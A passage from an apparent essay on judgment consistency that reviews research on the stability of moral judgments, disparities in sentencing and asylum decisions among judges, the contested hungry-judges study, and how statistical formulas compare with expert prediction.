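The calculations so far assume that each case has one right answer. Suppose instead that 10 of the officer's 100 files are open, meaning that he may properly either waive the fee or charge it. Then up to 10 of his 18 changes of mind may involve no error, but at least eight of his 200 verdicts, or 4%, are still wrong. In general, if a share u of cases is open, the lower limit drops from d/2 to (d − u)/2, or to zero if u is larger than d.

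Fischman calls cases without a single right answer indeterminate. He studied 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York Immigration Court in 2003, where judges received cases roughly at random. One judge granted 2% of claims and another 89%. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong, and the error rate would be that low only if the judge in the middle of the range were always right. If a fifth of the claims were indeterminate, the minimum error rate would be 10%. The judges could have made no mistakes only if at least 84% of the claims were indeterminate. These figures cover disagreements about fact as well as law, since some judges may have been more willing to believe the applicants.

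Indeterminacy weakens the case for replacing the judges but doesn't eliminate it, because few people would accept that 84% of asylum claims could properly go either way. Fischman also mentions scholars who accept that bureaucratic controls would make asylum judges more consistent but oppose such controls, partly because they might lead to more errors.

A more radical objection is that moral questions have no true answers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein themselves say in their book that the error equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgments, because the idea of a true value is much harder to apply to them. Sentencing is an evaluative judgment, so the figures above for the judges and machines hold only if there is a right sentence.

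The argument from incompatible verdicts requires less than this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong use "correct" in a sense that quasi-realists can accept. Quasi-realists think that moral judgments express attitudes but that people can still properly call them true or false. A relativist, who thinks that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, could also accept part of the argument. Two officers with different standards might both be right about tenant A, but one officer who gives A both verdicts under the same standard can't be right both times. Demaree-Cotton adds that people who deny that moral judgments are true or false in any sense can still call it unacceptable for a verdict to depend on wording. They would need a reason other than the risk of error, and one possible reason is that it is unfair.

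### Consistency as fairness

Suppose any sentence between three and seven years is permissible for a crime. Two equally culpable defendants get three years and seven years because a clerk sent their files to different judges. Neither sentence is wrong on its own, but the defendant who got seven years seems to have a legitimate complaint. Fischman describes this as comparative injustice. He thinks it matters more when the law doesn't determine the outcome but legal or moral considerations still call for equal treatment.

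He also notes that Westen doubts the idea. On Westen's view, unequal sentences are just evidence that a judge departed from the law in at least one case. That view doesn't fit the example as it stands, because both sentences are within the permitted range. Westen could say that the second defendant is relying on a further standard, that a sentence shouldn't depend on who the judge is. That may be right, but then the complaint is about how the court chose between permissible sentences, and the defendant can make it without claiming that seven years is too long for the crime.

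Consistency also makes verdicts predictable, which is useful whether or not they are correct. Fischman quotes a 1932 opinion in which Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that settling a rule of law may matter more than settling it correctly. People can plan around a court whose decisions they can foresee, even if the judges agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the law.

These are good reasons to prefer a consistent machine when several verdicts are acceptable, but they don't help anyone choose between consistent machines. A machine that always gives three years treats the two defendants equally, and so does one that always gives seven. One that always gives eight also treats them equally, although both then spend at least a year too long in prison.

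## How stable people's moral judgments are

Until recently, psychologists seldom checked how often people reverse a moral judgment when they see the same case again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed the research for their 2022 paper and found only one study that had examined this directly.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Participants recruited online, nearly all of them British, read six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. They rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed to make them less likely to remember the stories. The analysis covers the 288 people who came back and passed an attention check both times.

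| Dilemma | Correlation between weeks | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Roughly half of these changes were only in strength, such as from 6 to 7. But 14% of all ratings switched sides of the scale, with an average jump of 3.6 points, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. If each dilemma has one right answer, 14% switching sides means that at least 7% of the ratings were on the wrong side.

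Transplant had the fewest changed ratings and the fewest crossings, yet its correlation is lower than Baby's, probably because most participants agreed about it.

The crossings were spread across many participants. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33% crossed it once and 16% twice. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of crossing on every dilemma, the figures would have been about 40%, 40% and 16%. So most people's judgments seem to be a little unstable. Psychologists who use a single dilemma to identify utilitarians (people who favour whatever does the most good overall) would give about one participant in seven a different label a week later.

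### Beyond sacrificial dilemmas

These dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another, so they might produce unusually unstable verdicts. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their results with earlier ones. In the only direct study they had found, Helzer and colleagues asked people for yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas and repeated the questions at least eight days later. Both studies reported a correlation of 0.66, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged six separate correlations. A person's average should usually be more stable than a single answer, because random variation partly cancels out.

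Moral questionnaires differ widely in how stable people's scores are over time. The Moral Judgment Interview, which measures how people reason about moral problems, had a test-retest correlation of 0.44, while a similar instrument, the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, had one of 0.72. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how far people agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One team found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 for its five scales, and another found 0.46 to 0.75. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate, but this threshold is a convention, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that philosophers can use it to decide when to trust a judgment.

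Those studies used different scales and delays. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) more directly compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and items from a questionnaire that treats morality as a form of cooperation. All three kinds of judgment were about equally stable on three measures, so the dilemmas are probably not the source of the instability.

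Long-held opinions may be more stable. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that an attitude tends to survive a direct challenge when people see it as having a moral basis. Someone with a settled view of capital punishment may well give steadier answers than a participant who first saw the shark dilemma last week. Asking a question once can't distinguish these people. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* criticises developers for almost always asking each person only once when they use surveys to learn which moral preferences an AI system should follow.

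### Learning or scatter

A changed verdict can be a sign of good judgment. The officer ought to change his mind about A if a colleague gives him a sound argument for excusing illness. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited their participants back for a third week and included 241 of them in the analysis.

People who change their minds for a reason should generally stick to the new verdict. Suppose instead that someone's answers vary at random, with the same probability p of saying yes every week, whatever they said the week before.

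1. A change from yes to no has probability p(1 − p), and so does a change from no to yes.
2. The next answer undoes the first kind of change with probability p and the second kind with probability 1 − p.
3. Both kinds are equally common, so on average the next answer undoes half of all changes, whatever p is.

In the third week, people who had already crossed the midpoint on a dilemma had about five times the odds of crossing it again, compared with people who hadn't. The researchers concluded that changes did not generally persist, but the odds don't directly show how many lasted. Crossings made up 14% of ratings the first time and 12% the second. Together with the odds, these rates imply that very roughly a third of the people who had crossed went back, while 9% of the others crossed for the first time. If the changes had been purely random, closer to half would have gone back. Some changes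 may therefore have been lasting, although people can also stick to an answer just because they remember giving it.

Participants' own accounts give little support to the idea that they changed their ratings for reasons. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. This group made 17% of all the rating changes between the first two weeks, so its members changed about as often as everyone else. Scores for open-minded thinking, enjoyment of hard thinking and resistance to tempting wrong answers hardly predicted who would change. The researchers admit that people are often wrong about why they judge as they do, and that one of these scales worked badly.

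A stronger test would give a random half of the participants an argument against their verdict and ask the other half simply to judge the case again. Some answers will change even without an argument, and the second group would show how many. Asking again some weeks later would show whether the effect of an argument lasts.

Even with this design, researchers have to judge for themselves which influences are reasons that bear on the case, because a bad smell and a good argument could both push everyone's judgments in the same direction.

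### Disgust

Psychologists call an influence incidental when it has nothing to do with the case. Incidental influences could explain some of the week-to-week scatter, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list several candidates, including tiredness, alcohol and a smelly bin beside the computer. For each of these they cite studies on both sides. (A famous claim about hungry parole boards belongs to the same family.)

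Disgust is the best test of the idea because researchers have studied it so many times. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Schnall and colleagues reported four experiments in which participants smelled a bad odor, sat in a disgusting room, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a video. Disgust led to harsher moral judgments each time, though in three of the experiments this depended on how sensitive participants were to their own bodily sensations.

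In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water and asked them to judge acts such as shoplifting and taking bribes. The bitter group's ratings were 1.09 standard deviations harsher than the water group's and 1.22 harsher than the sweet group's, which are very large effects for a small difference in what people drank.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made moral judgments more severe by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01. They regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments changed other things along with disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*,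 found that participants with a hand in ice water judged offences more severely than those with a hand in imitation vomit, so discomfort rather than disgust may have produced the effect in some experiments. But in a second study, the imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offences.

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues later tested the bitter drink on a much larger scale, reporting 11 replications with 1,137 people in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. People found the drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. But on a 100-point scale of wrongness, their average rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after a sweet fruit punch. One analysis found the bitter group harsher than the water group, but disgust is not a good explanation,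 because the bitter group was no harsher than the fruit punch group.

*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two further samples with 1,412 people in total. Disgust had no direct effect on moral judgments in these samples, and sensitivity to bodily states, which had seemed important in 2008, made no difference.

Some failed replications deserve less weight than others. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated a Japanese study that had found an effect of 0.88, and found effects between −0.05 and 0.03 in 498 people. However, participants who wrote about something revolting reported no more disgust than those who wrote about their day at home. The experiment shows that the method failed to elicit disgust online, but it provides little evidence about how disgust affects moral judgments.

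Disgust may still be relevant to morality. Landy and Goodwin find fairly good evidence that wrongdoing can disgust people. They distinguish this from the claim that unrelated disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more. Only the second claim would make moral judgments depend on unrelated conditions such as a bad smell in the room.

### Order and wording

The evidence that the order of cases influences moral judgments is much stronger, and it extends to people who study moral dilemmas for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree.

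In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers tried to eliminate the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In Push, someone shoves a man into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops him there through a trapdoor. On a scale where 7 was "extremely morally bad", Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Order made less difference to Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18). The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

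The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than other academics. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among ethics specialists or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem.

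The order in which people see cases isn't always an irrelevant influence like a bad smell, because it affects what they have had a chance to notice. People who have just condemned Push may go on to condemn Switch through the consistency reasoning that Kumar and May describe. If so, people who judged Switch first should come to judge it just as harshly once they have seen both cases. Researchers could test this by asking everyone to rate both cases again at the end.

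Schwitzgebel and Cushman ended with a question that comes close to this test. After judging the cases, participants said whether using a person's death as a means to save others is morally worse than causing it as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect holds. By then they had all seen both cases in their pair, so learning could not easily explain any remaining difference. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% for Switch first and 62% for Push or Drop first. The more worrying effect of order on philosophers' principles has therefore not held up, although the effect on verdicts has.

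The follow-up also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one with a 25% chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers who saw such a case first, 32% took the gamble when the options were worded as lives saved, and 79% took it when the same options were worded as deaths. Among the other academics, 43% and 83% did.

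Some of these people may have taken the two wordings to describe different outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that "200 people will be saved" can suggest at least 200, and "400 people will die" at least 400. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then appear when participants see the opposite wording in a second scenario. Instead, their choices moved closer to an even split.

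In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five influences of this kind on philosophers and laypeople. Describing the outcomes of a gamble as lives saved or lives lost again had the strongest effect, and the only clearly significant one on philosophers. Laypeople were also more willing to have a man divert a shark when the question mentioned the five swimmers he would save than when it mentioned the fisherman he would kill, but Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. An earlier study had reported that philosophers judge their own acts differently from other people's, but this was probably not a real effect in either group. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies that the way they asked for a judgment could reverse which of two actions people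 rated as more moral.

Of the incidental influences on moral judgment, order and wording have replicated best, but neither explains the changes Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both weeks, with only the names altered, and 14% of the ratings still changed sides. Nobody has identified the cause of most of those changes. An office that gave its officers every file in a fixed order and standard wording would remove two known sources of inconsistency, but it should still expect some verdicts to change if the officers judged the same files again.

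## How much judges differ on the same case

People who call judges inconsistent often confuse two claims. One is that different judges give different verdicts on the same case, which is a lack of agreement between judges. The other is that a single judge's verdicts shift with hunger, tiredness or mood, which is a lack of repeat consistency.

### One file, fifty judges

In 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes the results. Over six weeks, the judges received up to 30 presentence reports, which probation officers write to inform the sentencing judge about a crime and an offender. The organisers chose the first 20 from real cases typical of the courts' work and changed the names and dates. Here are five of these cases. The sixth harshest and sixth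 most lenient sentences show how much the judges disagreed even without the extremes.

| Crime | Harshest | Sixth harshest | Median | Sixth most lenient | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax offences | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Selling heroin | 10 years | 6 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
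| Theft from an interstate shipment | 7½ years | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | Probation |
| Possessing barbiturates to sell | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | Probation | Probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases when Partridge and Eldridge ignored the five harshest and five most lenient sentences. Parole would have narrowed some of the gaps. The extortionist could have applied for it after one year under the shortest sentence and after six years and eight months under the longest.

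Judges may take less care when nobody will actually go to prison, and a few of the sentences they returned were unlawful. Partridge and Eldridge thought this made little difference, because judges with more than five years' experience differed just as widely over crimes they dealt with regularly. All the judges also worked from the same report, so the experiment left out the disagreement that could arise in practice if two probation officers described the same defendant differently.

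Only about three of these 50 judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient) in each of 13 cases. Twenty-nine had an average rank within three places of the middle, and 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and the ten most lenient in another. One judge gave the second harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. In Sibony and Sunstein's terms, there was much more pattern noise than level noise.

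Each judge might still have had consistent principles. Partridge and Eldridge say that every judge could perhaps have explained all 13 sentences rationally, but that the explanations would have had to differ from judge to judge. For example, they asked the judges how they would have sentenced a doctor convicted by a jury if the doctor had pleaded guilty instead. Twenty-four would have given the same sentence and 19 a lighter one. A judge could apply either policy consistently. But agreeing on this question would hardly have narrowed the range of sentences, and neither would agreeing on any other single issue they tested, such as heroin addiction or previous arrests.

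A national survey came closer to finding why judges disagree. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence the offenders in 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, including the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. For the 208 judges in the main analysis, the facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and judges' general harshness or leniency for another 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. About two-thirds of that came from judges giving different weight to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Together, these differences in harshness and weighting accounted for about as much of the variance as the facts of the case did.

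The judges also disagreed about what a sentence was for. Clancy and colleagues asked them to name their main goal in some of the cases, and a majority chose the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate him. The judges named their goals after passing sentence, so some may have chosen a goal to fit the sentence. Still, they faced the same kind of question as the housing office, which had to decide what a late fee was for, but each judge had answered it alone.

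Clancy and colleagues thought the real disparity was probably larger than their figures, because they hadn't measured how much one judge's sentences change over time. This doesn't quite follow, because a judge's foul mood on the day of the interview would already have affected the sentences, and so the measured differences between judges. Since each judge sentenced each case only once, neither study can separate lasting disagreements from passing moods.

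### Real cases and random assignment

In a real court, usually only one trial judge decides each case, so researchers can't compare several verdicts on the same file. They can compare judges' records instead if the court assigns cases at random. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of strong and weak cases, apart from chance differences that matter less as the number of cases grows. Suppose two judges would each grant half of all asylum claims, and each receives 100 at random. Their grant rates will usually be within about 14 percentage points of each other. A much larger gap is good evidence that the judges differ.

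*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found gaps several times that size between judges in the same US immigration court. It used decisions from January 2000 to August 2004 and compared judges who had each heard at least 50 claims from people of one nationality.

| Court | Applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Colombian | 5% | 88% |
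| New York | Albanian | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco | Indian | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | Chinese | 9% | 81% |

If the two Miami judges had decided the same claims at these rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them. By the earlier calculation, if each claim had one right answer, more than 40% of their combined verdicts would have been wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that the judges with unusual records aren't necessarily the ones making mistakes, since a generous judge might be right when a strict majority is wrong.

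Courts did not assign every case at random. Some sent cases involving unaccompanied children to a particular judge, and cases that came back normally went to the judge who had first heard them. These exceptions seem much too limited to explain an 83-point gap. Comparisons between cities are less reliable. Chinese applicants won 76% of their cases in Orlando and 7% in Atlanta, but the two cities may have attracted people with different claims.

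The same researchers also studied asylum officers, who interview many applicants before their cases reach a court. They called an officer an outlier if the officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the regional average. This threshold depends heavily on the average. One region granted 72% of Chinese applicants' claims, so an officer had to be 36 percentage points from the average to count as an outlier, while in another region, which granted 15%, about eight points was enough. The first had three outliers among 42 officers and the second had 31 among 52, but the different thresholds make these figures hard to compare. Two other regions are fairer to compare because their overall grant rates were similar, at 35% and 38%. Only 6% of officers were outliers in one of them, compared with 35% in the other. Officers in some offices therefore seem to agree much more than those in others,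 and the researchers suggest that training and supervision may be the reason.

Wide gaps between judges have persisted. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, by TRAC, a research organisation that analyses government records, covers about six years of decisions up to August 2025. Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco, and the gap in New York was almost 90 percentage points. These ranges are harder to interpret than the older ones because they combine applicants of all nationalities and because grant rates fell sharply nationwide during those years. A judge who joined the court late in the period would look harsher than one who had served throughout, even if the two would have agreed about every claim.

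Since then the courts have become much stricter. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026. The Trump administration had replaced much of the bench, and 279 judges had resigned or lost their jobs in less than two years. Three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided claims throughout the 2021–2026 fiscal years also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points.

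Judges probably agree more often when they both deny most claims. Two judges who each deny 94% of the same claims can disagree about at most 12% of them, whatever the merits of the claims.

Judges' average sentences can also hide disagreement about individual cases. Anderson, Kling and Stith's *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* compared federal judges with similar caseloads in 1986–87, before the US sentencing guidelines took effect. It estimated that two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in their average sentence. That is much smaller than the ranges of ten years or more in the 1974 experiment, but the two results are compatible because a comparison of averages leaves out pattern noise.

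### The parole boards and their lunch

The best-known evidence for the second claim comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges who headed parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. About 65% of prisoners got a favourable ruling at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then fall back on the easier choice of leaving a prisoner where he is. They didn't measure the judges' mood and couldn't tell whether food or rest caused the recovery.

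No judge in the study by Danziger and his colleagues saw the same file before and after lunch, so its conclusion depends on the early and late cases being equally strong. The researchers thought they were, because the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, asked people who worked in the system and got a different account. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. This ordering would make refusals more common towards the end of a session even if hunger had no effect. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline in approvals remained when they controlled for legal representation. This answers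 the objection about lawyers, but it can't rule out other differences between early and late cases. For instance, a lawyer with several clients might present the strongest case first.

The psychologist Andreas Glöckner found another possible explanation in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge with six minutes left before lunch, who can guess roughly from the file how long a case will take, might start only a case that will fit. That case is more likely to end in refusal, while a longer, more promising one waits until after the meal. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce a marked decline in favourable rulings within sessions even if hunger had no effect on any verdict. He concluded that the original study had probably overestimated the effect of hunger, though hunger may still have a smaller effect.

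The size of the decline is another reason for doubt. If a few hours without food could cut a prisoner's chances from 65% to almost nothing, people in other jobs should also make much worse decisions before lunch, and someone would surely have noticed.

### Sleep, football, heat and fasting

Researchers have since looked for similar effects in much larger sets of court records. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) reported that US federal sentences from 1992 to 2003 were about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks went forward, when people have lost sleep, than on nearby Mondays. Holger Spamann, a law professor, reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on how the researchers had transformed the sentence lengths and which cases they had left out. Better methods showed no significant effect. In later data, from 2004 to 2016, sentences were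 on average shorter on the Monday after the clock change.

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, examined 207,000 US immigration cases from 2000 to 2004 and estimated that a 10°F rise in outdoor temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. Spamann traced this estimate to data and coding errors and to the selection of cases. Correcting the errors reduced it by about two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the analysis to 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed sign, and the larger sample ruled out an effect as big as the original.

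In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Expected losses and surprise wins made no difference. The effect came mainly from judges who had earned their bachelor's degrees at the university, as one would expect if disappointment were the cause, and it fell mostly on Black defendants. But an effect that appears only after certain results and mainly among certain judges needs to be confirmed in new data, and even if it is real, it is little evidence about judges who don't follow the team.

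The Ramadan study is better designed than the parole study, because fasting hours depend on the calendar and a court's latitude rather than on the order of the day's cases. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) covers roughly half a million cases and 10,000 judges. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily fast was longer. Higher courts reversed their decisions less often, and the researchers found no increase in reoffending.

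More acquittals during the Ramadan fast are hard to reconcile with the idea that hunger makes judges harsh. Ramadan isn't a clean test of hunger, since it is a religious observance that encourages mercy and also changes when people sleep and eat. But the result suggests that one judge's verdicts can change with something outside the case. The reversal figures make it less clear that the change was for the worse. If judges acquit more people during a fast and higher courts reverse them less often, their ordinary verdicts may be too harsh.

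### An argument that doesn't need hungry judges

The evidence that judges differ from one another is much stronger than the evidence that hunger or tiredness sways them. Differences between judges appear both in experiments with identical files and in real courts that assign cases nearly at random. The evidence on hunger and tiredness consists of a parole study with a serious design problem, two results that didn't hold up under reanalysis, one narrow finding about football, and one finding about fasting that points in the opposite direction.

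Individual judges may still be inconsistent. The disputed studies tested particular causes of inconsistency, and people can also change their verdicts for unknown reasons, as they did with the moral dilemmas. To measure how often judges repeat their own verdicts, researchers would have to give them the same files again after they had forgotten their first answers.

Premise 1 of the argument for machines therefore holds without the parole boards. The debating speech opened with them, but they are a weak example of a claim that has much better support. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, warns against using the hungry judges as a reason to bring artificial intelligence into law.

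The choice of example also affects what a machine would have to fix. If hunger were the main problem, a court could try more frequent breaks before replacing any judges, and few people would object to removing hunger's influence. But the judges in the 1979 survey disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with robbery and about whether prison should deter, confine or reform. A machine that took over all their cases would need answers to those questions, and someone would have to defend those answers.

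## Formulas compared with expert judgment

If judges disagree partly because they weigh the same facts differently, one remedy is to fix the weights in advance. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly on predictions such as whether a student will do well or a prisoner will reoffend. They compare clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the information mentally, with actuarial prediction, in which a formula combines it. They can check both kinds of prediction against what happened, but they can't check prison sentences or answers to trolley dilemmas this way.

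### The record since 1954

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the modern debate with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which drew on only about 20 comparisons of formulas with experts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136, and in almost all of them the formula was at least as accurate as the expert.

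*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither was clearly ahead. Formulas also cost much less to run.

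Dawes had made a stronger claim in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), writing that he knew of no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same codable information. Both findings could be right, because an expert who beats a formula may have known something the formula's inputs left out.

Dawes thought that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' codings did.

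### A formula made from an expert

Researchers normally build such a formula from past outcomes, but sometimes they have none. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. He proposed fitting a formula to the expert's own judgments and using it in place of the expert.

Suppose a housing officer guesses how many days late each of four tenants will pay rent next month. He has two cues (pieces of information to predict from) for each tenant: whether they already owe rent and whether they have lost working hours.

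| Owes rent | Lost hours | Actual days late | Officer's guess | Formula fitted to officer | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | 12 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean squared error | | | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

The officer's guesses average nine days for tenants who owe rent and five for those who don't, so his policy adds four days for owing rent. They average ten days for tenants who have lost hours and four for the others, so his policy adds six days for lost hours. The formula that best fits his guesses therefore starts at two days and adds four for owing rent and six for lost hours. In fact, owing rent adds six days and losing hours adds four. The officer has the weights reversed, and so does the formula. The formula still has only a third of his error, because it applies his policy consistently, while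 each of his guesses departs from that policy by two days. The formula in the last column adds five days for each cue and has an even smaller error.

In this example the officer's scatter cancels exactly, but with real data that takes many cases. His departures from the formula may also reflect a belief rather than scatter. For example, he may think that owing rent and losing hours are worse together than the sum of the two. A formula that only adds would leave out this belief along with his moods, and if the belief were right, the formula could do worse than he does.

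Goldberg tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. All 861 patients had a diagnosis to check against. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas fitted to those ratings averaged 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the others, the formula was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

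The lens model equation explains when this should happen. It treats the expert as someone who sees the outcome only through the cues, as if through a lens:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning | Average in Goldberg's data |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | How well the best additive formula predicts the outcomes from the cues | 0.46 |
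| Rₛ | How well an additive formula predicts the expert's judgments from the same cues | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of those two formulas | 0.68 |
| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The first product is the accuracy that comes from weighing and adding cues. The second is any accuracy the expert gains in other ways, such as by spotting meaningful combinations of cues. Replacing the expert with the fitted formula raises Rₛ to 1, which removes the second product and leaves G × Rₑ. With Goldberg's averages, following the policy perfectly raises accuracy by about 0.072 and losing the other skill lowers it by about 0.046, so the formula is more accurate by roughly 0.03. The psychologists had some skill that the formulas missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than that skill added.

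In the four-tenant example, the cues predict lateness exactly, so Rₑ is 1 and only the first product remains. Since G is 0.92 and Rₛ is 0.87, the officer's judgments have a correlation of about 0.8 with actual lateness, while his formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.92.

Goldberg also found that the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings predicted the diagnoses better than most of the formulas did. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse (0.33). Averaging cancels out one person's bad days and some of the differences in how people weight the information. But it requires every expert to judge every case, which few courts or housing offices could afford.

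### Almost any weights will do

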